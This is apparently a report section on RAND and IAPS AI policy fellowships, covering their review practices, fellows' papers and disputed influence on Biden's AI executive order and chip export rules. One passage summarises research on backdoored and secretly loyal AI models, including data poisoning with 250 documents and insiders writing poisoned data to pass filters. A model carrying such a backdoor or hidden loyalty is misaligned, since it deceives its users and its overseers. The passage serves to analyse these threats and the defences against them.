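Advice to government can also be public. *Possible Options for Unlocking and Securing U.S. Energy for AI Production* (Mahmood, Byrd and colleagues, 2025), which RAND published as a working paper, answered a National Science Foundation request for ideas on a national AI action plan. *Accelerating Large-Scale Grid Infrastructure Projects to Win the AI Race* (Arciniegas Rueda, Bain and colleagues, 2025), a short perspective on the related problem of the power grid, lists 66 barriers to supplying more electricity. Neither paper is good evidence of what fellows do, because RAND's page for the first names its five authors without giving their jobs, and Arciniegas Rueda is a senior economist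 on RAND's staff.

### Review at RAND and IAPS

RAND applies its quality standards when a project starts, while it is under way, and when there is a product to review. It first issued the standards in 1997 and has revised them four times. The latest version, *Standards for High-Quality and Objective Research and Analysis* (2022), has six headings: engagement (talking to people with a stake in the research), inclusion (taking account of all the important perspectives), relevance, rigor, transparency, and legitimacy (ethics, conflicts of interest and independence).

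Suppose a team wanted to study how many H200 chips the United States should let China buy. At the start, RAND would ask whether the answer could still affect a decision and whether the team planned to consult chip companies as well as security officials. Partway through, it might ask whether a change in the licensing rules had made the question outdated. At the end, it would check that the recommended limit followed from the evidence and that the paper disclosed its assumptions, limitations and sources of support.

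RAND's *Research Integrity* adds that RAND screens projects for conflicts of interest, trains staff to avoid them and requires disclosure. But the standards do not specify how many people review a paper, or whether a fellow's mentor can be one of them. These details matter for a newcomer's work because a mentor who helped choose the question may be slow to see its flaws. On Think Tanks describes a formal system, common at some American think tanks, in which review is mandatory and written. The think tank decides in advance which products need review, who appoints the reviewers and what criteria they use.

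RAND does not put everything it publishes through the full process. It approves working papers for circulation but warns that they may not have been formally edited or peer reviewed. Mahmood and colleagues' energy paper carries this warning. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, the RAND study of how the United States and China could check each other's computing, is also a working paper.

The process IAPS describes is closer to feedback than to formal review. Fellows get comments from their mentors and IAPS staff, and can also ask people elsewhere. Banerjee and Aarne thank nine people for comments on their report about AI integrity, including Erich Grunewald, who has written for IAPS, and Tom Davidson, who has written for Forethought, another research organization. Such readers may know the subject better than a formal reviewer would, but unlike a formal reviewer, they usually can't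 hold up a paper until its authors fix the problems.

That report contains a small error that either think tank's procedures should catch. Banerjee and Aarne write in the summary that over 60 percent of federal employees use AI daily, but the body of the report cites an August 2024 survey and gives a figure of 64 percent for those who use it daily or several times a week. The error does not affect the argument, though it appears in the part a busy official is most likely to read. One error is not enough to rank the two think tanks' procedures.

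### The Alstott proposal

RAND's standards apply to its research, but its staff can also circulate documents that RAND has not adopted. One example is Jeff Alstott's April 2023 licensing plan, which he said had gone to about 40 congressional staffers. According to *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, he wanted Congress to adopt requirements to "constrain the proliferation" of advanced AI systems. He told other recipients that the plan was "not a RAND report", and RAND said he had asked for secrecy because the plan was not yet final.

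The label made clear that RAND had not endorsed the plan. But the staffers presumably knew where Alstott worked, so the plan could benefit from RAND's reputation without passing RAND's review.

Early advice could also reach the government openly. Mahmood and colleagues also gave officials advice that may not have been formally peer reviewed, but RAND published it with their names and a warning. Alstott could have asked RAND to release his plan in a similar form, though RAND would have had to approve the release.

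Alstott was a senior scientist, and there is no evidence that a fellow has done the same. The case is still relevant because fellows' memos and briefings can also reach officials without the checks that a published report gets.

### Banerjee's report on AI integrity

Dave Banerjee's report with Aarne is the fullest published example of an IAPS fellow's work. Banerjee and Aarne ask how someone could secretly alter an advanced AI system and what the US government should do about it. They combined published research on attacks with an assessment of who might carry them out and how, but ran no experiments.

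Information security specialists divide their subject into confidentiality (keeping secrets), integrity (preventing tampering) and availability (keeping systems working when people need them). AI companies lose money when their services go down, so they have a strong incentive to protect availability. RAND's report on model weights deals with confidentiality. Banerjee and Aarne think integrity has received too little attention.

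They distinguish between sabotage, which makes a model work badly, and subversion, which makes it work for the attacker. Sabotage is fairly easy to detect because the model does worse on tests. The simplest kind of subversion is a broad political bias, such as sympathy for the Chinese Communist Party. Evaluators can find this by asking the model many political questions, though they may disagree about what a neutral answer would be.

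A backdoor is harder to find because the model behaves normally until a trigger appears. For example, a military drone might not attack vehicles with a particular mark on the roof, and tests without the mark would not reveal this. The most serious kind is a secret loyalty, which needs no trigger. Banerjee and Aarne believe that current models lack the abilities a secret loyalty would require but may soon have them.

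An attacker can plant a backdoor by putting malicious text where a developer will collect training data. The report cites Anthropic research in which 250 malicious documents were enough to backdoor models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, as weights are also called. Banerjee and Aarne use this result to work out how good a developer's filter would have to be:

- The 250 documents average 1,150 tokens, or small pieces of text, which makes about 287,000 tokens in total.
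- A filter that catches 99.9 percent of poisoned text lets through one token in every 1,000, so the attacker has to plant 287 million tokens.
- A very large model might train on 100 trillion tokens, of which 287 million is only 0.00029 percent.

With a filter that catches 99 percent, the attacker would need only 29 million tokens. Real filters also remove some good data, so a stricter filter may make the model less capable.

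The calculation is useful, but it depends on a large extrapolation. The model in the example has 5 trillion parameters, nearly 400 times as many as the largest one in the cited experiments. If bigger models need more poisoned documents, the attacker's job is harder than estimated. The attacker also has to get the text into the training data, and later training might remove the backdoor.

An insider could do better by poisoning the smaller, mostly private datasets that developers use to refine a model after its main training. The insider could study the filters and write text to get past them, and Banerjee and Aarne suspect that companies check this data less carefully.

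They recommend four kinds of defense: securing the computers used to build models, checking the training data, examining the finished model, and restricting what the model can do in case the other three fail. They find all four underdeveloped. They argue that auditors examining a model need access to its weights as well as the ability to ask it questions. The Foundation for American Innovation cites an experiment that supports this argument, in which auditors found a model's hidden goal only when they had its weights and training data.

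Their proposals for the government are specific:

- Intelligence agencies would try to break into AI companies' systems, and private security firms would try to poison models on separate test equipment.
- The National Institute of Standards and Technology would write voluntary standards with three levels. The lowest would protect against a team of about ten professionals with up to $1 million, and the highest against 1,000 people with almost $1 billion.
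- The Department of Homeland Security would run a center where companies and security agencies share information about attacks. Companies would need legal protection to share details of data poisoning without breaking antitrust law.
- Government research agencies would hire three program managers to fund work on detection, secure infrastructure and control of untrusted models.

The exercises in the report's first proposal could become mandatory in their third year for AI companies with large federal contracts. A company that depended on government work would probably consider that a regulation, so the report's conclusion is not quite right to present these steps as free of regulatory burdens on industry.

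An article by the Foundation for American Innovation on secret loyalties in government AI also repeats the report's division of hidden objectives into three types. This suggests that at least one person at another think tank read the report, but it isn't evidence that the report changed policy.

It is unclear how much of the report Banerjee wrote as a fellow. IAPS presents it as his fellowship work, but the title page lists him as an associate researcher, which is a staff title, and Onni Aarne as co-author.

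### Adan's commentary on safety institutes

Sumaya Nur Adan's main product was a shorter paper, *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024). She and her co-authors had a deadline because they were writing for officials who were due to meet in San Francisco on November 20 and 21, 2024. AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI systems and study their risks. Nine countries and the European Union had agreed to bring their institutes, or similar offices, into a network, but had decided little about how it would work.

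The commentary covers what the network should work on, who should belong to it and how members should cooperate. Adan and her co-authors set criteria, compare other international bodies and reason about the trade-offs. They suggest choosing work by whether a topic is urgent and important, whether it suits the institutes' technical skills, and whether members would achieve more together than separately. They conclude that standards, information sharing and safety evaluations best meet these criteria.

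Adan and colleagues recommend three tiers of membership, noting that bodies such as the World Trade Organization already have tiers. Countries with established institutes would be core members with votes. Countries whose efforts were just beginning would be associates, which could join working groups but not vote. Companies, universities and international organizations could be observers.

This structure gave them a way to deal with China, which was too important to ignore but might not be wanted by the United States as a full partner. China could be an associate, or the network could invite particular Chinese researchers and institutions as observers. They suggested several candidates, including a center at Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Lab.

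Adan and colleagues are more cautious about AI companies. They say companies could contribute expertise to some working groups, but advise against giving the whole network early access to unreleased models, because some members had weaker computer security than others and companies might stop cooperating if their secrets went to ten governments instead of one or two. They also propose a small secretariat to keep the work going between meetings, with permanent seats, probably for Britain and the United States.

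This advice is sensible, and it reached officials while the network was still taking shape. The network started with the ten expected members and without China, according to its mission statement of November 21 (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). Even if the network had followed the commentary's advice on topics, it would be hard to give the commentary credit, because governments had already agreed in Seoul in May 2024 to work together on all three.

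Adan's co-authors, Oliver Guest and Renan Araujo, have written other research for IAPS. The commentary does not explain who had which idea. Adan later co-founded the Center for AI Security and Access and began a doctorate in computer science at Oxford.

### Papers by RAND fellows

RAND confirms that some of the people who have written for it were fellows, but not all. RAND says one of them, Kevin Wei, was a fellow from 2023 to 2025 and is now an adjunct technical analyst. Wei has degrees in law and computer science. Much of the work on RAND's list appeared in academic journals and conferences rather than as RAND reports.

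*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, which Wei wrote with three others, came out in 2024, in the middle of the fellowship. It examines regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over the rules meant to restrain it. This was an awkward subject for a RAND fellow because critics had accused RAND's main AI donor of a conflict of interest over Anthropic. The paper is some evidence that fellows could study how AI companies influence policy, but it does not show whether RAND or its donors encouraged them to.

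Wei was also first author of a nine-author 2025 paper on human baselines, the scores people get on tests used to evaluate AI models. A claim that a model beats human experts at biology means little if the people tested were a few students rather than experts. The paper argues that researchers should measure human performance more rigorously and report it more openly, and it provides a checklist for doing so. Better baselines could help officials decide whether a model is dangerous enough to restrict.

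Gabriel Kulp's work is closer to engineering. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines features built into chips that could help outsiders check how developers use the chips. A chip might keep a secure record of its work that an inspector could read later. The paper presents such mechanisms as a way to support responsible development while growing computing power creates risks of misuse.

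A footnote identifies Kulp as a RAND Technology and Security Policy Fellow at the time and attributes the views to the author, not RAND. The ten-author paper is therefore a fellow's work but not a RAND product. The nearest thing to a RAND report by Kulp as a fellow is probably *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, also from 2025. The two papers complement each other, since security features in chips are among the methods the RAND study covers.

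Besides writing papers, Kulp was starting to build and test prototypes of secure computing equipment as a fellow, to protect the most sensitive AI data centers, according to MATS's *Gabriel Kulp* page. A working prototype could show officials that a security rule is practical, which is difficult to do in a policy brief.

Other fellows write for a wider audience. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, lists Marianne Lu, a TASP fellow, as a contributor.

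### Bourcicot's work with The Future Society

IAPS's Applied track offers practical work like Yvette Bourcicot's 2026 project with The Future Society on state AI safety laws and verification.

After a state requires AI developers to publish safety plans, someone still has to decide what an adequate plan contains and who will read it. If developers must also report serious incidents, the state needs a form, an office to receive it and staff who understand the incidents described. IAPS does not specify which laws Bourcicot worked on or what changed as a result.

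She was well prepared to bring senior people together to work on verification, the other part of the project. According to IAPS, she had led teams that wrote personnel policy for 1.4 million Army soldiers and civilians, and had worked for Facebook, Airbnb and Match Group. She had also co-written the Defense Department's first governance framework for AI-enabled weapons and represented the United States in weapons talks at the United Nations.

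Few recent graduates could get senior officials to attend a meeting they organized. But Bourcicot's seniority makes the fellowship's contribution harder to identify, since many of the same people might have accepted her invitation anyway. The Future Society, which also has experience running conferences and workshops, could reasonably claim part of the credit.

### Shared credit and private work

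IAPS features work by four former fellows on its recruitment page: Banerjee, Adan, Bourcicot and Severin Field. Field published a blog post on AI researchers' views about self-improving AI. IAPS had about 69 fellows in its first three cohorts and presumably chose four of the more impressive projects, so they are a poor guide to what a typical fellow produces.

Credit is hard to divide even for published work. Burga co-wrote *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* as an IAPS fellow with researchers from another think tank, the Center for New American Security. RAND's page *Daniel Gonzales* lists a publication with Kulp as first author and Gonzales, a senior scientist with a doctorate in physics, as second. The first author usually does most of the work, but the senior partner may have supplied the idea, the contacts or a crucial correction, and at IAPS even the research question often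 comes from the mentor.

Authors' seniority does not reliably show which papers fellows wrote. Robin Wang, a co-author of Kalra, Wang and Arciniegas Rueda (2025), was a graduate student, but he was at RAND's own School of Public Policy and nothing in his biography describes him as a fellow. Publication dates can also mislead. Wei's paper with Lennart Heim on reporting AI incidents appeared in 2026, after the fellowship ended, though Wei may have done much of the work before then.

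Private work is even harder to count. RAND and IAPS fellows can also write for a single official, who may want the advice kept private. A comment that persuades a senator's aide to delete one clause from a bill may matter more than a 40-page report, but it will not appear on any list of publications. The FAS fellowship, by contrast, requires each fellow to publish a memo, so anyone can count the memos and compare them with later policy.

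## Reported influence on the Biden administration's AI policy

It is hard to tell whether a think tank has changed a policy because much advice to officials stays private. Most of the debate about such influence concerns two cases under President Biden. RAND staff helped with the 2023 executive order on AI. A researcher from CSET, the Georgetown think tank that Jason Matheny founded, moved to the White House and worked on chip export limits.

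### A test for claims of influence

Suppose a RAND researcher proposes that companies report their largest data centers to the government, and a year later the president orders them to do so. The researcher may have caused the order, or may have suggested something officials already planned. Several kinds of evidence can help to tell the difference. From weakest to strongest, they are:

- Similar text: the policy resembles the proposal. People who work on the same problem read the same papers, so they often reach the same answer independently.
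- Earlier timing: the proposal came before the policy. This means the researcher did not copy the government, but someone else may have had the idea earlier still.
- Documented participation: think tank staff are known to have given officials advice or drafts. The officials may have ignored them.
- Testimony from a decision-maker: someone with power over the policy explains what the advice changed. Officials can misremember, and some have reasons to play down outside help.
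- Counterfactual evidence: something indicates what the government would have done without the think tank, such as an official draft from before the advice arrived. Outsiders rarely get to see this.

Proof that Jeff Alstott, the RAND scientist behind the 2023 licensing plan, influenced the order would not prove that RAND's fellows did. Alstott and Matheny had both worked in the Biden White House and knew officials there, but most newcomers on a first fellowship have no such contacts.

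### What Executive Order 14110 required

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. It covered civil rights, jobs and privacy as well as security, but the argument about RAND mainly concerns section 4, on safety and security. Section 4.2 required the Commerce Department to set up a reporting system within 90 days for companies developing or intending to develop "dual-use foundation models" (Federal Register, *Executive Order 14110*, 2023). These are general-purpose AI models that could pose a serious risk to security, for instance by helping non-experts make biological weapons.

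The companies had to keep the government informed about:

- their training plans, and how they protected training from tampering
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they protected them from theft
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for harmful behavior, and what the company had done to make the model safer.

Until the government issued guidance on testing, companies had to report any test results they already had on certain dangers, including biological weapons and a model's ability to copy itself. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report each cluster's location and computing power.

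Commerce could decide which models and clusters the rules covered. Until it did, they applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (single calculations, such as an addition or multiplication). For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. The rules also covered any cluster that could theoretically perform 10²⁰ operations per second and had fast enough connections between its machines. At its theoretical maximum speed, a cluster of that size would reach the 10²⁶ threshold in about 12 days. Real training runs use perhaps a third to a half of that maximum, so three to five weeks is more realistic.

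A compute threshold is convenient because developers plan how much computing they will use before training. *Frontier AI Regulation*, a July 2023 paper, lists some drawbacks. Any definition will probably include some harmless models, and someone could further train an openly released model that was just below the threshold.

In July 2023, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and other companies had voluntarily promised to share safety information. Fortune (2023) reported that Biden's order required this of the most powerful AI companies. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives presidents some control over industry for national defense. Section 4.2 required only disclosure, so companies did not need a license and Commerce could not use it to stop them from releasing a dangerous model. President Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025, according to the Congressional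 Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

### Alstott's proposals and the order

Six weeks before Biden signed the order, *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott, 2023) gave a Senate subcommittee six recommendations. Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, later wrote to Matheny that the order "captures all six." The table compares the recommendations with the order.

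| Alstott's recommendation | Executive Order 14110 |
|---|---|
| Owners of large clusters report them, secure them and check who is running very large computations | Owners report clusters; Commerce proposes rules for cloud companies with foreign customers |
| Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations follow responsible security procedures | Developers report what security measures they have taken |
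| Independent experts assess these models, and unsafe ones can be held back | Developers report their red-team results; section 4.2 gives no power to hold models back |
| Companies and government get a safe harbor for sharing safety problems | Section 4.2 creates no safe harbor |
| Companies that sell synthetic genes, or machines that make them, check their customers | Officials develop a screening framework that includes customer checks; research funders require its use |
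| Suppliers screen synthetic genetic material above a certain length for pathogens | The same framework covers screening for dangerous sequences |

Cruz was right that the order covered most of the same subjects. It also used Alstott's figure of 10²⁶ operations, which he described as several times more than any existing AI system had needed. But it left out the strongest parts of the proposals. A company with poor security could comply with section 4.2 by reporting it. The gene synthesis rules applied through federal research funding, so a private buyer without such funding could still use a supplier that ignored the framework.

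The cluster threshold was different too. Alstott's example was a cluster with more than 10,000 advanced chips. To reach the White House's threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second, a company would have needed roughly 50,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, depending on the precision of the calculations. So if the White House started from RAND's numbers, it changed them.

The matching figure of 10²⁶ is also weak evidence, because *Frontier AI Regulation* had used it as an example two months before Alstott testified. It is a round number several times higher than what companies had used so far, which made it an obvious choice for anyone who wanted to cover the next generation of models but not existing ones. Alstott was already circulating his licensing plan in April, so he could have suggested the figure earlier in private, but someone else could also have done so before him.

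The resemblance and the timing are therefore consistent with influence but do not show that it happened. The case for RAND's influence depends much more on what its staff did.

### Politico's report on RAND

In December 2023, Brendan Bordelon reported in Politico that RAND had played a key role in Biden's executive order on AI. Bordelon discussed the story with a colleague in Schreckinger's *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy* (2023). He had obtained audio of an internal meeting at which RAND employees expressed concerns about its work on AI. Some feared that, since taking money from Open Philanthropy, RAND had become a way to get effective altruist ideas into policy.

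The recording is good evidence that some RAND employees were unhappy but weaker evidence about the order, since an employee worried about a donor's influence may know nothing about what the White House did with a colleague's draft.

In a September 2024 letter to Matheny, Cruz wrote that Matheny had acknowledged, days before Biden signed the order, that RAND had helped to draft it (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). A RAND spokesperson later described the work as initial recommendations for some provisions. Cruz also cited Politico's reporting that Alstott and other RAND staff had provided "substantial" written drafts and were particularly involved in section 4.

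Cruz opposed the order and had reason to choose the most damaging details, but he had no obvious reason to invent RAND's milder account. Even that account establishes that RAND participated, so the dispute is about how much of the drafting it did. Some retellings went further than this evidence allows. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023) described RAND's work as including "drafting the final documents." Giving officials a draft is different from writing the version the president signs, because officials can rewrite or discard a draft.

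The harshest criticism came from an unnamed AI researcher in the Politico article, as quoted by the conservative site Liberty Nation. The researcher said RAND had been the "initial recommender" of key provisions, rather than just helping the administration carry out its own priorities. In the researcher's view, this turned RAND from a technical assistance operation into an "influence operation."

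RAND spokesperson Jeffrey Hiday replied that RAND exists to do research on important topics and share it with policymakers. Sella Nevo, who ran RAND's Meselson Center, told VentureBeat that the Politico article had a "conspiratorial tone" and that advising policymakers "is literally what we do."

RAND and the researcher who criticized it seem to agree that RAND proposed some provisions first, which is the most important fact. They disagree about whether a think tank should do that. The researcher's position is hard to defend as a general rule, because nearly every think tank report recommends something the government has not yet decided to do. It would also forbid an environmental group from suggesting a new pollution limit.

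The criticism of RAND's secrecy is more persuasive. Alstott's testimony was public, so outsiders could object to his licensing plan, but they could not object to drafts that RAND kept private. RAND could have answered this criticism by publishing the drafts after Biden signed the order, when the need for confidentiality was much weaker.

### What RAND may have changed

Only part of RAND seems to have been involved in the order. Nevo said that neither he nor the Meselson Center, now part of CAST, had been directly involved or known about it. He thought the center's work might have indirectly influenced parts of the order that did not deal with security. Since the center worked on gene synthesis screening, the provisions on that subject are an obvious possibility.

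Nevo also co-authored RAND's report on protecting model weights, which came out around the same time as the order and covered one of its subjects. He told VentureBeat that the provisions on weights were already in the voluntary commitments companies had made to the White House months before that report. This is the closest thing to counterfactual evidence in the case, and it suggests that the government would have wanted information about the security of weights whether or not RAND sent it a draft. It does not rule out RAND's influence on the provisions, because Alstott or Matheny could have advised on the commitments too.

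The White House also listened to other people. Biden had put Bruce Reed, a deputy chief of staff, in charge of developing the AI strategy. *The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order*, a Politico profile, describes Reed meeting Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google, and two of Harris's colleagues in the spring of 2023. By then, Reed already suspected that the public was not worried enough about AI, so he probably did not need RAND to persuade him to act.

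Reed and the officials who wrote section 4 could say what RAND's drafts changed, but none of them is known to have done so publicly. Without their testimony or the earlier drafts, the most reasonable guess is that Biden would have issued an order on advanced AI anyway and that RAND affected some of its details. Those details could still matter, since a threshold ten times lower would have covered more companies, and a rule that covered models but not clusters would have made training runs easier to hide.

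RAND did not get everything its leaders wanted. Matheny and Alstott had both argued for licensing in 2023, but the order did not include it. Biden may have rejected the idea, or his lawyers may have doubted that he could require licenses without a new law.

### Whether any fellow took part

No fellow is publicly known to have worked on the order. The reports name Matheny, RAND's president, and Alstott, a senior scientist. The "other RAND staff" who supplied drafts could in principle have included a fellow, since RAND had at least one by then, Kevin Wei, whose fellowship began in 2023. A fellow could also have done background research for Alstott without dealing with the White House.

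In a September 2024 letter, Cruz told Matheny to identify all RAND employees, fellows, researchers, contractors and consultants who had worked on the order or advised the government about it before publication. The Senate Commerce Committee set a deadline of September 27. The letter was the best opportunity to find out whether fellows took part, but RAND does not appear to have published a reply.

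The questions in Cruz's letter are more useful than some of its claims. Cruz described Matheny as a current member of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Matheny had left nine months earlier. He also called Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of AI companies, although its money came mainly from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Cruz spent much of the rest of the letter on a separate dispute, accusing RAND of helping the administration censor social media.

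IAPS fellows could not have worked on the order, because the first cohort started in July 2024. IAPS itself had very little time to influence it. In October 2023, Semafor's *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* reported that the institute had started publishing research in late September.

### Cruz's letters about borrowed staff

Two months before he wrote to RAND, Cruz had raised the separate possibility that outsiders were influencing policy by working inside the agencies. Axios' *Scoop* (2024) reported on his inquiry in July. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin* lists letters to the Federal Trade Commission, the Commerce and Transportation departments and the National Science Foundation. Cruz wanted to know who had joined these agencies through the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA), which lets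 universities and nonprofits lend staff to federal agencies.

President Biden's executive order on AI told agencies to take more than 100 actions, some of them within 180 days. In April 2024, the White House announced that agencies had completed all the 180-day actions and hired 150 people into AI jobs. The letter to the Transportation Department (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024) asked who had done the work, given how few people had been hired, and suggested that it might have been staff borrowed under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act.

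The numbers do not show this, because agencies could also have paused other projects or given existing employees more work, as the same letter acknowledged. Many of the actions were reports and guidelines, which career officials routinely write.

Cruz had a better point about disclosure. Citing a Government Accountability Office report, he wrote in his letter that agencies did not have to report IPA assignments to the federal personnel office. That would leave Congress without a central list of the borrowed staff, their home organizations or their work. He asked the Transportation Department for each person's title, office, duties and written agreement. A public register of these details would help both critics and defenders of the programs, who now have to rely on a few well-known people as examples.

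He also claimed that "large AI technology companies" were influencing policy from inside the administration, but his evidence was mostly about wealthy individuals. He cited a Politico report that Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was using the act to fund associates in the White House science office, and a New York Post report that Moskovitz was paying for fellows at the National Security Council, the Defense Department and the Commerce Department. Both men had large interests in technology, but neither was running Google, OpenAI or Anthropic.

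The fellows Cruz had in mind probably included those of Horizon, the nonprofit that Open Philanthropy helped create. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* found current and former Horizon fellows at the Defense, Homeland Security and State departments in 2023. Horizon runs placement fellowships, and its fellows are not RAND fellows, but the two organizations are connected through Matheny. According to Cruz's letter of September 2024, Matheny sat on Horizon's board, so he had some responsibility for the program.

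### Ben Buchanan's move from CSET

The best-documented case of influence through personnel is Ben Buchanan, who was not a RAND or IAPS fellow. He was a professor at Georgetown and directed a project on AI and cybersecurity at CSET. Matheny brought him into the White House to help with AI policy, according to records the Washington Examiner obtained under the Freedom of Information Act and described in *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (Washington Examiner, 2026).

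Matheny worked in the White House from March 2021 to June 2022. Buchanan came to the White House under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act while on leave from his professorship. Georgetown kept paying his salary and benefits, and the federal government reimbursed the university at the end of each month.

If the government repaid Georgetown in full, taxpayers paid for Buchanan's time in the White House, even though CSET got nearly all its money from Open Philanthropy. Critics of the act often assume that a donor pays for a borrowed official. Cruz had described the act as a way to obtain talent "at no cost" to agencies, which may be true of some placements but apparently not of this one.

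The Washington Examiner reported that some people saw a conflict of interest because Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic around the time Matheny and Buchanan joined the administration. Donors often choose people who already agree with them, and the Examiner acknowledged that Matheny and Buchanan's ties to CSET did not mean that the think tank or its donors were dictating their views.

The dates support that more innocent explanation. Open Philanthropy made its first grant to CSET before the center opened in 2019, when Anthropic did not yet exist. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021, so he cannot have backed CSET at the start to protect that investment. Later grants are harder to defend on the same grounds.

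Buchanan told the paper that he had "scrupulously complied with all legal and ethics rules" and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. He said Congress had passed the act to bring technical academics into government, and that both Biden and Trump had used it to hire AI experts.

This is a good answer to the charge that he was working for CSET or Moskovitz, but it does not explain how he came to be chosen. Open Philanthropy's money had helped build a center where people could become experts on AI and national security. When Matheny needed such an expert, he hired one from that center, which he had founded. Nobody had to give Buchanan instructions for the money to affect who was available to advise the president. The same could be true of a RAND or IAPS fellow who later joins the government, though a few months on a fellowship would probably affect someone's views less than years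 at CSET.

Buchanan clearly took part in making policy, and by June 2023 he was Biden's special adviser on AI. But he was then working for the president, so his decisions can't be credited to CSET without evidence that its research changed his mind or that its staff kept advising him, and the hiring records don't provide that evidence.

### The two chip rules

The Washington Examiner called Buchanan's part in restricting chip exports to China one of his main achievements in the White House. It then reported that Anthropic had asked the new Trump administration to keep the export controls, and that Trump ultimately rescinded "the rule restricting chip exports." There were two main rules, more than two years apart, but a reader could easily conclude from this account that Buchanan helped write a single rule, which Trump then abolished.

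| | October 2022 controls | January 2025 AI diffusion rule |
|---|---|---|
| Main target | China | Most of the world, in three groups of countries |
| Main method | Licenses for advanced chips and the equipment used to make them | Licenses and limits on the number of chips, with exemptions for close allies |
| AI model weights | Not covered | Covered for the most advanced closed models |
| Under Trump | Kept, with changes | Rescinded in 2025 |

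The October 2022 controls were meant to stop China from buying the best AI chips or making its own. The 2025 diffusion rule, which the Biden administration issued in its last days, addressed the broader risk that Chinese companies might get chips through third countries and that other governments might build huge data centers outside American control. A data center in Poland or India, for example, could have faced a limit under the rule even if it had no Chinese customers.

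Buchanan was already at the White House when the 2022 export controls came out, although Matheny had left four months earlier. ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber* introduces an interview in which Buchanan discusses the "small team" at the White House that moved early on the controls. One person can make a real difference on a small team, but the first Trump administration had already restricted chip sales to the Chinese technology company Huawei, so some tightening was likely even without anyone from CSET.

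Anthropic's later support for export controls is poor evidence that the 2022 rule was designed to help it. At the time, the company was less than two years old and had not yet released a chatbot. It might still have expected to benefit from weaker Chinese competition, but so would every other American AI developer. By January 2025 Anthropic was much larger and had more to gain, so the charge of a conflict of interest is more plausible for the diffusion rule. But by then Buchanan had been away from CSET for several years, and any influence it had on him was probably weaker.

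The 2022 controls predate both fellowships. By the time of the diffusion rule, RAND had fellows and the first IAPS cohort had finished its program. One member of that cohort, Tao Burga, co-wrote a paper on securing the AI chip supply chain. But working on the same subject as a rule is even weaker evidence of influence than writing something that resembles its text, and the Washington Examiner does not name any fellow who worked on the diffusion rule.

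## Influence on the executive branch since January 2025

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, Biden's order on AI, on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed his own AI order, which directed agencies to review what they had done under Biden's and called for a new AI Action Plan. On May 13, two days before companies had to start complying with the AI diffusion rule, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

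### What survived

The compulsory reports on training runs and red-team tests ended when Trump revoked Biden's order. Section 4 of the order had required them, and Ted Cruz said RAND staff had been particularly involved in that section. RAND's best-documented contribution to federal AI policy therefore lasted less than 15 months.

The diffusion rule, which would have limited how many chips Gulf states could buy, annoyed chip companies. It also provoked a backlash from allies, according to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), which treats the rule's end and Trump's AI deals with Gulf states as signs of a new strategy.

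Trump kept two other Biden policies. One was the October 2022 controls on chip sales to China, which he kept with changes. The other was the AI Safety Institute, the Commerce Department office that tests advanced models. According to Fortune (2026), the administration renamed and restructured the institute but did not close it. Announcing the new name in 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards." But in the same statement, quoted by The Daily Signal, he promised that the office would evaluate commercial AI systems and keep them secure to national security standards.

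The survival of the chip controls and the testing institute is weak evidence of the fellowships' influence. The controls predate the fellowships, and several other governments set up similar testing institutes without any help from RAND.

### Tracing chip location verification

Location verification is the idea most likely to have passed from these think tanks to the Trump administration. It involves checking where a chip is, for instance by timing its reply to a trusted server.

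In 2024, IAPS published *Location Verification for AI Chips*, by Asher Brass and Onni Aarne, which proposed the timing method as a way to catch smuggled chips. IAPS now describes Aarne as best known for work on this and other controls built into hardware. RAND's work was less direct. Its 2024 working paper *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, by Gabriel Kulp, Daniel Gonzales and colleagues, examined chips that stop working without a renewed license and chips that can connect only to a fixed set of others. Both use a chip's own features to enforce export controls, but neither checks where the chip is.

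In July 2025 the AI Action Plan directed the Commerce Department and two White House offices to explore using location features on advanced chips to ensure that the chips were not in countries of concern. Two months earlier, Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, had introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on exported advanced chips.

The table applies the test used for Biden's order.

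| Kind of evidence | Evidence on location verification |
|---|---|
| Similar text | IAPS and the Action Plan both propose checking chips' location through their own features |
| Earlier timing | IAPS published its paper the year before the plan |
| Documented participation | None known on this subject |
| Testimony from a decision-maker | None known |
| Counterfactual evidence | None known; Cotton's bill shows that the idea had another route to the White House |

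The evidence that IAPS influenced the plan is weak, since it consists only of IAPS having written about the subject first and in similar wording. The wording is not very close, because IAPS described a particular method and the plan only asked officials to explore the subject.

Many others could also have suggested it. The White House science office led work on the plan, which drew on more than 10,000 public comments, according to the House Science Committee (2026). Just Security lists OpenAI, Anthropic, CNAS and CSET among those who submitted comments. CNAS is an especially plausible source because Aarne had written about secure chips with its researchers in early 2024, and Tao Burga worked with others there on the chip supply chain as an IAPS fellow. If CNAS passed the idea on, IAPS and one of its fellows might deserve part of the credit, but nobody has shown that it did.

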